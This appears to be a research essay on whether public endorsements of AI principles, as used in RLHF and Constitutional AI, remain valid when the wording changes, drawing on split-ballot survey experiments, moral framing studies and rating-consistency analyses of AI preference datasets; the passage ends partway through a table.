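# Keeping public endorsements of AI principles valid when the wording changes

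## From a survey answer to a rule for an AI system

A value specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train or evaluate the system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. Company staff write most of this text, but developers have sometimes asked members of the public what it should contain and turned their answers into rules. The rules used in training are usually worded differently from anything those people read. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that a small change of wording can change how many people say yes, so a reworded rule may not keep the original's support.

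### How a model learns from comparisons and from principles

Developers first train a large language model on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next. At that stage, it continues a text instead of answering a question. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant breeding. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, much of it based on signals about which answers are better.

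Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes those signals from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict, as a number, how much the contractors would like an answer. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

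Values learned from human judgments are spread across tens of thousands of separate judgments, too many for anyone to read and summarize. Partly for this reason, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human judgments with written principles. A constitution, in this sense, is a value specification made of natural-language principles that developers train a model to follow. In the first of the method's two stages, the model answers a provocative request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers prompt it to criticize its answer against a principle and then rewrite the answer, and they train a model on the rewritten versions.

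The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model compares the answers instead of a human contractor. The language model produces two answers to one request. A feedback model receives the conversation, a single principle and the two answers, labeled A and B, and assigns a probability to each label. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues used this procedure only for harmlessness and kept human judgments for helpfulness.

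The principle is part of the question that the feedback model answers. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, drew one at random for each pair of responses, and generated 182,831 comparisons, an average of more than 11,000 per principle. One of the 16 asked for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Removing "polite" would slightly change the question behind thousands of training examples. Only an experiment can show how much that would change the finished model.

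Value specifications have since grown longer and more discursive. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution*, which explains the reasons behind each value. Claude models use it to generate training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. The constitution is written primarily for Claude and favors precision over accessibility, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. A text that works well for training a model may be one that no pollster would use in a survey, in which case somebody has to translate between the two. Even a faithful translation guarantees little about the model's behavior because, as Lambert points out, outsiders do not know how much effort a developer puts into making the model follow its document.

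### Why developers ask the public, and what they collect

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to broader "human values". Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should rework them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) took up that suggestion in *Collective Constitutional AI*, building a constitution from the votes of about 1,000 US adults. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey about the Model Spec, adds that a model's default behavior is powerful and that no single institution should settle it for everyone.

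OpenAI also names legitimacy as a goal. Public approval of a developer's rules gives people a reason to accept them that they wouldn't have if the developer had worked alone. But that reason is only as strong as the link between what people approved and what the developer used, which depends heavily on what the developer collected.

A survey can ask participants to vote agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "AI should be respectful". It can also ask them to rank model answers, as OpenAI did, by showing them a request and four candidate answers to put in order. Or it can ask them to give reasons in their own words, usually alongside a ranking.

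An endorsement here means one person's recorded agreement with one particular text. A voter who clicks "agree" has endorsed only the exact words shown. Someone who ranks a gentle answer above a blunt one has not endorsed any rule, and the ranking fits "be respectful", "be warm" and "avoid giving offense" equally well. A written reason, such as "the second answer talks down to the user", narrows the possibilities, but it concerns one conversation, and somebody still has to generalize from it. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it may have misunderstood what they meant.

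Rankings and reasons may well be richer evidence of what people want than votes are. People who rank answers see actual behavior, while people who vote on a statement may approve of respect without picturing a single case. Huang and colleagues also note that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to carry it out. But a developer who derives a rule from rankings and reasons is still guessing that people would endorse it, and has to ask them to find out.

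### What a split ballot can show

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused only by the wording of a question. It is hard to establish that the wording was the cause. Suppose 80 percent of a sample approve a principle in March and 70 percent of another sample approve a reworded version in June. The wording may explain the drop, but so may news between the two surveys or a different mix of respondents. Asking the same people both versions creates another problem, because they may remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

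A split-ballot experiment avoids both problems. The researcher randomly divides one sample in half and gives each half a different wording of the same question at the same time, keeping the rest of the questionnaire the same. A coin flip or the last digit of a phone number can determine which half each respondent joins.

Each respondent has two potential answers, one to wording A and one to wording B, but the survey records only one of them, so nobody can observe the effect of the wording on a single person. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, the two halves of the sample are similar on average in age, politics, patience, and everything else that nobody measured. The share who agree in the half that saw wording A, p(A), therefore estimates the share of the whole sample who would have agreed with that wording, and p(B) does the same for wording B. The difference p(A) − p(B)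 estimates the average effect of the wording.

With 500 people in each half of the sample and opinion divided about evenly, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly six percentage points, so a gap of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

In *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column from her time as director of surveys at CBS News, Frankovic describes a classic experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half the sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. In the first group, 75 percent would not allow the speeches, while only 54 percent of the second group would forbid them.

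Sampling error aside, the 21-point gap means that at least 21 percent of respondents would have taken a different position on the speeches had they received the other version. The true share could be higher because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For the same reason, a gap of zero would not prove that the wording affected no one. Frankovic calls double-digit differences like Rugg's the exception, and cites a 1989 survey about a speech by an "admitted communist" in which 34 percent would forbid the speech and 35 percent would not allow it.

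Rugg's result appears to violate description invariance, the requirement that a preference stay the same when the same thing is described differently, because a government that does not allow a speech forbids it. Frankovic offers two explanations. The first is that "forbid" is a strong negative, while "allow" can suggest approval as well as permission. If respondents understood the words that way, they were judging two different proposals and could reasonably answer differently. The second is that people without strong opinions avoid both options, in which case the wording did partly determine the answers. The split ballot measures the difference in responses but doesn't show which explanation is right, and deciding whether two sentences describe the same thing takes a separate argument.

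### Where the text changes

Between the survey and the trained model, and for as long as the developer keeps the document in use, the text can change at four points:

1. When someone writes the question. Organizers draft statements, and moderators tidy up or reject the ones that participants submit.
2. When someone edits the answers into principles, by merging statements that look alike or by inferring a rule from rankings and reasons.
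3. When someone puts the principles into a training format, such as an instruction for choosing between two answers.
4. When the developer revises the document.

Changing the wording while drafting a survey question can skew the answers, but it can't undo an endorsement because nobody has voted yet. All later changes happen after people have voted, and voters normally don't see them.

The rules for an AI system may be revised indefinitely. OpenAI has changed the Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, in response to public feedback, problems found in testing, shifts in policy and new products, and Anthropic expects to keep correcting its constitution too. A revision can change what a rule does without changing its wording. The Model Spec gives each policy a level of authority, and a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the policy against abuse ranks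 below such a request. Any user could switch off a rule about respect set at that level, but not if a revision moved the same sentence to a higher level.

Participants in the study by Huang and colleagues voted, for example, on the statement "AI should be respectful", but the principle used in training read "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers used two formats because participants found general statements about what an AI should do clearer, while Constitutional AI needs instructions for picking between answers.

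There is a fair case that the rewording changed nothing important. It kept the key word, and the researchers tried to change each statement as little as possible. They had also told participants that they would use the rules to instruct the chatbot directly, so no voter should be surprised that the statements became instructions.

Still, the original statement sets a standard that each answer can meet or fail, while the training principle compares answers with each other. Suppose a user has a bad business plan and there are two candidate answers. One tactfully explains that the plan will lose money, and the other praises the user's courage and leaves out the losses. Someone who thinks AI should be respectful could accept either answer and may much prefer the frank one, but a feedback model instructed to choose the *most* respectful response may pick the flattering one. If both answers are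 rude, neither meets the original standard, but training on the principle still rewards the less rude one.

We can't tell from the wording alone how often such cases come up or whether they affect the trained model. Huang and colleagues list translating statements into the training format among the possible threats to their claim that the principles validly represent the public's preferences, along with merging similar statements and the way statements were selected.

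Claiming that the public approved a rule raises two questions when the rule's wording changes. First, when does an endorsement of the old text still count for the new one? Carry-over is the term for cases where it rightly does. Second, when it doesn't, should the developer restore the old wording, test the new wording on a fresh sample, or ask the original voters again?

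## How wording changes survey answers

In the 1980s, the psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski described four steps in answering a survey question: understanding it, recalling relevant thoughts, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to the answers offered. This is a simplification, since people often rush or skip steps. But a change of wording can alter the answer at any step, and whether an old endorsement still counts depends a good deal on which step the change affected.

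### Understanding the question

Sometimes changing the wording of a question changes its meaning. In January 2019, pollsters asked half of a sample of Americans about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about the availability of "good jobs". Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* reports that 60 percent of the first group saw plenty of jobs and 48 percent of the second saw plenty of good ones. This difference doesn't require anyone to be confused or inconsistent, because a town can have many jobs but few good ones.

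"Welfare" is a harder case. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of national problems. A random half of respondents hear "welfare" and the other half hear "assistance to the poor". In 2014, according to the polling center AP-NORC (2020), 62 percent said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 19 percent said the same of welfare. Only 12 percent thought it spent too much on assistance to the poor, compared with 49 percent for welfare.

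The gap is also steady over time. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 rounds of the survey with about 29,300 respondents. The share answering "too little" averaged 43.7 points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor", and the gap stayed between 38 and 47 points.

The different answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are not necessarily irrational. Many Americans use "welfare" for a few cash programs, while assistance to the poor could include school lunches, clinics and job training. Respondents who understood the words that way were judging two different budgets. Alternatively, both groups may have thought of the same programs, with "welfare" also bringing waste and fraud to mind, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

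However, when YouGov surveyed 1,105 US adult citizens in June 2024 about "government welfare" or "government assistance", with half seeing each term, it found no significant difference. The questions differed from those in the GSS, and with about 550 people in each half, the survey could have missed a small gap, but not one of 40 points. Perhaps "the poor" matters more than "assistance" because it specifies who gets the money, or perhaps "welfare" has become less off-putting.

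People who write about question wording nearly always cite the welfare item. The GSS ran the same kind of experiment on ten other items, and wording changed the answers to most of them far less. The table gives the average gap in "too little" answers that Smith found between each pair of wordings, regardless of direction.

| Usual wording | Alternative wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 |
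| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | 4.0 |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | 1.0 |
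| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | 0.7 |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | under 1 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 |

The median gap is four points, and it would have been hard to guess in advance which wording changes would matter most. Promising to solve the problems of big cities won far more support than promising to assist them, yet promising to improve and protect the environment made almost no difference. So an editor who feels sure that two versions of a sentence are interchangeable may well be right, but that feeling is weak evidence that they are.

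The crime item shows that a wording effect can also change over time. "Halting the rising crime rate" implies that crime is rising, which became false during the 1990s. The gap fell from 12.3 points in 1994 to 4.6 in 2004. Smith suggests that more respondents may have noticed the error, but also that "law enforcement" may have become more attractive over the same years.

A change in wording can also have too little effect on answers. In another Pew experiment, respondents read about an imaginary election with one million voters. When one person had voted despite being ineligible, 41 percent called it a major problem. When 10,000 had, 69 percent did. That is a rise of only 28 points for a problem 10,000 times as large, which suggests that many people were reacting to the idea of illegal voting and paid little attention to the number. If people respond to the general idea of a sentence, two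 texts that differ in something important can get equal support. A developer who rewords a principle and finds its approval unchanged therefore hasn't shown that the two versions mean the same thing.

### What comes to mind

Surveys often ask people about subjects they have never thought about. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive surveys, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart. The four-year difference should have been larger if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority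 held firm views on that question and the rest answered more or less at random.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Wording easily changes such answers because there is no opinion behind them. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse had blamed the public for unstable answers that were the fault of the questions. Someone with a stable view may interpret a vague question one way this year and another way two years later. Achen calculated that people's underlying views looked quite stable once he allowed for this kind of error. Whichever of them is right, one answer to one version of a statement is a noisy record of what someone thinks.

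John Zaller offered a middle position in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations, some favoring a policy and some opposing it, and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the time. In the simplest version of the model, if F favorable and U unfavorable considerations come to mind, the chance of a favorable answer is F/(F + U). Someone who thinks of six favorable and four unfavorable considerations says yes 60 percent of the time. If a rewording reminds this person of two more objections, the chance of a yes falls to 6/12, or 50 percent, although the person has learned nothing and changed no belief.

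Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering because they don't already have one. His best-known evidence came from gambling experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein. Many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down, which makes it hard to say which one they really preferred.

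The same is sometimes true of moral judgments. *Moral preference reversals* (Sager) reports six experiments with 719 participants in total. When participants judged each act by itself, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the two acts side by side, the order reversed. Landy (2023) tested 134 students in the lab twice, about two weeks apart. The students' choices and ratings agreed with each other, but their judgments in a matching task differed sharply from both. Landy takes this as a sign that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments "on the fly".

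These last experiments changed the task rather than the wording, so they don't measure wording effects. They do show that we can't safely assume a stored opinion lies behind each answer. They also matter when choosing between voting and ranking to collect public input. People vote on principles one at a time but rank model answers side by side, so the two methods could give different results even with identical wording.

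### Forming a judgment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous framing experiment in 1981. They asked participants to choose between two programs to fight a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, program A would save 200 people, and program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people would die under program C, and under program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

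A and C describe the same outcome, as do B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. But 72 percent chose A and only 22 percent chose C. Most people avoided the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved and took it when they were described in terms of deaths. This looks like a plain violation of description invariance, and it's much harder here than with "welfare" to say that the wording named a different thing.

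Some critics argue that the two wordings don't give readers the same information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. The choice of words can also be informative. Someone who describes a program by its deaths may be hinting that it is a bad program, and a reader could sensibly take the hint. These objections probably explain some framing effects, but they would have to be checked case by case, and they are unlikely to explain every effect.

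*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project better known as Many Labs, repeated this experiment and 12 others on 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States, with 6,344 participants in all. The gain and loss frames again changed people's choices, and the difference was statistically significant in 31 samples, but the effect was about half its original size (d = 0.60, compared with 1.13). The statistic d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In percentages, the gap between the two frames fell from 50 points to somewhat under 30.

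Across the 13 experiments, the size of an effect depended much more on the experiment than on where the participants came from or whether they took part online. If this pattern holds for the sentences developers test, they can measure how a rewording changes approval in one reasonable sample and use the result as a fair guide to other samples. They could infer little from it about the effect of a different rewording.

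### Fitting the judgment to the answer options

Even people who know exactly what they think have to decide whether it amounts to a "yes". This may explain the 21-point gap between answers to the "allow" and "forbid" versions of Rugg's question about speeches against democracy. Rugg himself thought the wording had its effect before people reached that decision, by changing what came to mind. According to the textbook summary *It Depends How You Ask*, he thought that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent".

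In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999), the Dutch researcher Bregje Holleman tested whether "forbid" and "allow" questions measure different attitudes. If they do, perhaps because "forbid" makes people think about liberty, then answers to forbid questions should correlate more strongly with one another than with answers to allow questions on the same topic. Holleman ran two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, and in both, the two kinds of question measured the same attitude. People with similar views translated them into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb.

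This could produce Rugg's numbers if respondents' views range from strongly against the speeches to strongly in favor, and people say "yes, forbid" only if they are sufficiently opposed and "yes, allow" only if they are sufficiently in favor. Those in the middle would say no to both questions. Rugg's results would then divide into 54 percent who would forbid the speeches, 25 percent who would allow them, and 21 percent who would do neither. This middle group would account for the 21-point gap between the two wordings without anyone in it changing their mind.

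Holleman ran ten more experiments on what the answers mean to respondents, reported in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), and found that the extreme connotations of "allow" and "forbid" are only part of the reason people in the middle say no to both. Answers to allow questions also have less definite meanings than answers to forbid questions. "No, not allow" might mean a ban or just a refusal of approval, so allow questions group together people who think somewhat different things.

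Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the asymmetry again in the 1970s and reported it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Frankovic gives two further cases from 1989. In New Zealand, 13 percent agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31 percent disagreed that it should forbid them. In the United States, 19 percent said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32 percent said it should not allow them. Holleman's *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (2010), a meta-analysis of forbid/allow experiments going back to 1940, found that the effect was large on average but varied greatly across experiments.

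The Many Labs teams also repeated Rugg's experiment, but their result is hard to believe. They report d = 1.96 from 6,292 respondents, three times the 0.65 they give for Rugg, with a significant effect in 35 of the 36 samples. On a yes/no question, an effect that large implies a gap of 66 to 70 percentage points. About 85 percent of respondents would have had to refuse to allow speeches against democracy, while only about 15 percent would have forbidden them.

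A likelier explanation is that the analysis compared the percentage of people who answered yes to each question. People who support free speech say yes to "allow" and no to "forbid", so a sample made up mostly of such people would show a large difference between the two questions even if the wording had no effect. If so, the figure mostly measures support for free speech and does not show that the asymmetry has tripled.

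Rugg's percentages depend on whether people with no opinion are counted. Many Labs gives 62 and 46 percent instead of 75 and 54, most likely because it includes those people in the total. This reduces the gap from 21 points to 16.

**Acquiescence** is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals. About 60 percent agreed with the first statement and about 57 percent with its opposite. These shares total 117 percent, so at least 17 percent of the sample would have agreed with whichever statement they heard. A public vote on lines such as "AI should be respectful" has the same format, and some people who vote yes would also have agreed with the reverse statement. Asking people to choose between two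 opposed statements avoids this problem but makes the questions longer.

**Offering a "don't know" option.** Schuman and Presser also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone had heard of. Roughly 30 percent gave an opinion when interviewers didn't mention the possibility of having none, but only about 10 percent did when interviewers mentioned it. The extra 20 percent seem to have had no real opinion. However, Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that a "don't know" option also attracts people who do have an opinion and would rather not make the effort of working it out. A high share of "don't know" answers about a principle could therefore mean that people have no view or that they are tired.

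The choice of substantive answers also matters. Pew asked whether Donald Trump or Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the country's problems. When "both" was an option, 54 percent chose it, but with only two options the results could not show that majority. Respondents can also treat the options as information. In a 1985 experiment that Many Labs replicated, people reported watching less television when the scale of answers ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours" than when it started at "up to two and a half hours". They seem to have taken the middle of the scale as normal and placed themselves near it.

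### How far moral judgments move

Spending priorities and television habits are some distance from the values an AI system should follow. One might hope that moral convictions are sturdier.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is the largest review, covering 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of a moral problem, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. In experiments that showed each group one version, the average effect was d = 0.50, or a gap of roughly 24 percentage points if opinion divides about evenly. The effect did not differ significantly between students and other participants, or between online and laboratory studies.

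The true effect is probably smaller. Journals prefer striking results, and McDonald and colleagues found signs of this in their data, including a cluster of studies that barely reached statistical significance. After they corrected for the missing studies, the estimate fell to d = 0.22, or about 11 points on an evenly divided question, which is still enough to turn a 55 percent majority into a minority.

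Almost all of this evidence comes from one puzzle and its variants. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions of it, and 36 from other scenarios. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, similarly criticized Many Labs and urged researchers to test several versions of their materials. The average for scenarios other than the original disease problem was d = 0.46 before any correction, so the effect isn't limited to one text. But choosing between gambles with human lives is very different from voting on whether AI should be respectful.

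*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) is earlier and more optimistic. It responds to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, later one of McDonald's co-authors, who held that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without further argument. Demaree-Cotton replied that their reliability depends on how often the framing determines the answer.

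One of Demaree-Cotton's examples concerns a man who lies to sell a defective car, in one version to a friend and in the other to a stranger. Among participants who read about the stranger first, 88 percent judged that lying to the friend was worse, against 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference to mean that 22 percent of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78 percent would not. She averages over the studies that found an effect and concludes that about 80 percent of people would have given the same judgment in either order.

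McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a particular person would switch. The arithmetic supports them, because opposite shifts can cancel out, as they could in Rugg's experiment. In the car example, where the gap was 22 points, up to 12 percent of people could have moved against the trend. In that case 34 percent would have moved with it, and the order would have changed the answers of 46 percent. The share of people affected is therefore between 22 and 46 percent, and Demaree-Cotton's figure is the lowest possible one. For a question that splits 60 to 40 under one frame and 40 to 60 under the other, the range is 20 to 100 percent.

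The true figure is unlikely to be near the top of that range. To locate it, researchers have to show both versions to the same people, and only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis did this. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Limiting the conclusion to some judgments seems right, because across this literature certain judgments shift with the wording and others barely change.

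Demaree-Cotton's average is also weaker evidence about rewording than it first appears. Most of the effects she reviewed came from changing the order of the scenarios. The few that came from changing words involved replacing a named character with "you", and she doubts that this changes only the wording, since people know things about themselves that they don't know about a stranger called Jim. She also left out studies that asked participants to choose an action instead of judging one, including Tversky and Kahneman's.

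Even if the 80 percent figure is correct, it applies to individuals. Demaree-Cotton wanted to know whether a person is entitled to trust a moral intuition, and four chances in five may be good enough for that. But a developer who reports that the public approved a principle is making a claim about the overall result. In another experiment she cites, 66 percent of participants judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission when they saw the scenarios in one order, and 39 percent did in the other. By her method, 73 percent of people would have given the same answer in both orders, yet the order determined whether a majority judged the act worse.

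In the experiment most like editing a principle, changing one word shifted people's answers only slightly. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 people 15 short stories about questionable behavior and asked how far they agreed that it was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of the four words, preceded by "morally" for half of them. Average agreement on a nine-point scale was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy".

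These differences are small. The wording made no detectable difference for stories about deceit or about harm versus offense. It mattered more for stories about disgusting but harmless acts, where adding "morally" lowered average disapproval from 4.09 to 3.37. Both averages were on the same side of the scale's midpoint, so the wording changed how strongly people condemned the acts but not whether they did.

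Even a small shift along a nine-point scale can matter when people can only vote "agree" or "disagree", because those near the middle may switch sides. An average can hide these switches. Near-synonyms also don't always get similar answers. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes the research on whether moral terms are interchangeable as mixed. Larger changes of description have larger effects. In the dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley from five people toward one, Petrinovich (1996) found that participants' answers depended strongly on whether the text described saving the five or killing the one, although other framing effects in the same research were small or absent.

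### What weakens wording effects

Wording has less effect on the answers of people with strong opinions. Holleman's meta-analysis points to attitude strength as one reason the forbid/allow gap varies so much. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or vanish on matters such as abortion, where people have already made up their minds. She expects answers to everyday moral questions to be more stable than answers to trolley dilemmas for the same reason, though she grants that this needs testing.

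Opinions can also become more settled over time. During the Iraq war, CBS News and *The New York Times* asked some respondents whether "the result of the war" had been worth the costs, and asked others whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" had been. Early on, more people said yes to the second question. Frankovic reports that the difference later became small or disappeared. Presumably, most people had made up their minds about the war by then and took both questions to be about it.

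Encountering the opposite frame also weakens framing effects. James Druckman, in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), gave participants problems of the lives-saved and lives-lost kind, but showed some of them the opposite frame as well and had others discuss the problem in small groups. The framing effect was strong among people who saw only one version and didn't discuss it. It mostly disappeared among those who also saw the opposite frame, and among those whose discussion group included people who had read a different version. Discussion reduced the effect less when everyone in the group had read the same version. Exposure to the competing description seems to be what matters, and conversation is one way to provide it.

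In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, Burnett and Kogan ran a survey experiment on the text describing a ballot measure. The text could change which side won, even on contentious measures about individual rights. But the effect was much weaker when respondents also learned which prominent interest groups supported or opposed the measure. Voters who know where a trusted organization stands don't have to decide from the ballot text alone.

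Giving respondents more information does not always change their answers much. Pew asked whether every US state should keep two senators regardless of population, and told half the respondents that the population gap between the largest and smallest states had grown dramatically. Support for changing the system rose slightly, but a majority still opposed changing it. Expertise also seems to offer little protection against wording effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order effects as other people on the types of moral dilemma tested, even when they were experts on those issues, so having a panel of ethicists approve the principles would not solve the problem.

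A public vote on dozens of short statements about AI is close to the worst case for wording effects. Many participants have no settled opinion, no campaign has told them who is for and against, and they read only one version of each statement, alone. Showing people competing wordings, or having them discuss a principle before they vote, should make their endorsements depend less on the exact text, but it would also cost more and reach fewer people.

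### What the cause implies for carry-over

Suppose a developer rewords a principle, runs a split ballot and finds that approval drops from 75 to 60 percent. The developer can't tell from the drop alone what to do next, because it could have at least three causes.

The new text may mean something different, as "good jobs" differs from "jobs". If so, people who approved the old text have not approved the new one, even if both are popular. The developer can go back to the original wording or ask people about the new one. Approval dropped because respondents noticed a real difference and reported it correctly, not because they were fickle.

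Alternatively, many respondents may have had no opinion until they read the question and formed one from its wording. In that case, there was never much of an endorsement to carry over. Going back to the old text would restore the 75 percent, but some of those yeses would still come from acquiescence or from whatever the sentence brought to mind. These respondents need a better question, with some information and a real chance to say that they don't know.

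The remaining possibility, Holleman's, is that people hold the same attitude as before but the new words set a different threshold for saying yes. This is the strongest case for carrying the endorsement over, because the developer can fairly claim that the public's view is unchanged. But the developer still can't apply the percentage from one wording to the other. If the organizers included every principle that more than 70 percent approved, this one got in because of its wording, and a rival that fell just short may have been left out because of its own. A word such as "forbid" may also set a different threshold for a model's behavior, in which case the rule has changed even though the attitude hasn't.

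Simple checks can help separate the three causes. Asking people to say in their own words what a principle requires can reveal a change of meaning. Asking the same people the same question again a few weeks later gives an idea of how many had an opinion. If a tenth of them switch when the wording stays the same, a similar amount of switching between two wordings is to be expected. Offering a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement shows whether the people who moved were close to the line between agreeing and disagreeing. In practice a single gap will often mix all three causes, and even sixty years of research on "welfare" would not be enough to say exactly how much of those 43.7 points comes from each.

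## Wording effects in people's judgments about AI

Researchers have studied the wording of questions about AI for only a few years, and most of the relevant work had another purpose. Some of it re-analyzes ratings collected to train or evaluate models, and some comes from pollsters checking a single question. People often give different answers to similar questions about AI, but it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to wording.

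### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI researchers have spent years improving how they combine human ratings without checking whether the ratings express preferences. They sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude carries no information about a person's values. A constructed preference, formed on the spot, carries some information but may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as a rater misreading an answer. A genuine preference stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts their behavior.

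Ghafouri and colleagues propose using consistency checks to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. Scores that change when the same item is repeated later suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. The researchers acknowledge that these checks miss differences in how raters interpret an item. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent even though they are answering different questions.

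Ghafouri and colleagues tried the idea on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score language models' answers in conversation. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rate how harmful a request to a model is, from 0 to 100, without seeing any answer. To find similar items, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar content. On a scale where identical prompts score 1, they kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms and that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) in PluriHarms.

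Both figures overstate the problem. The PluriHarms ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the rating, such as how graphic a description of cruelty to a cat should be. In 106 cases, the rater gave a score more than 15 points higher to the request that the researchers also considered worse, as a consistent person might well do. In PRISM, only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It is 55 percent in an appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs.

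The three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent provide a cleaner test. They yielded 281 comparisons between two ratings by the same person. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 percent of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about manipulating its boron levels.

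| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | Within 15 points | Over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
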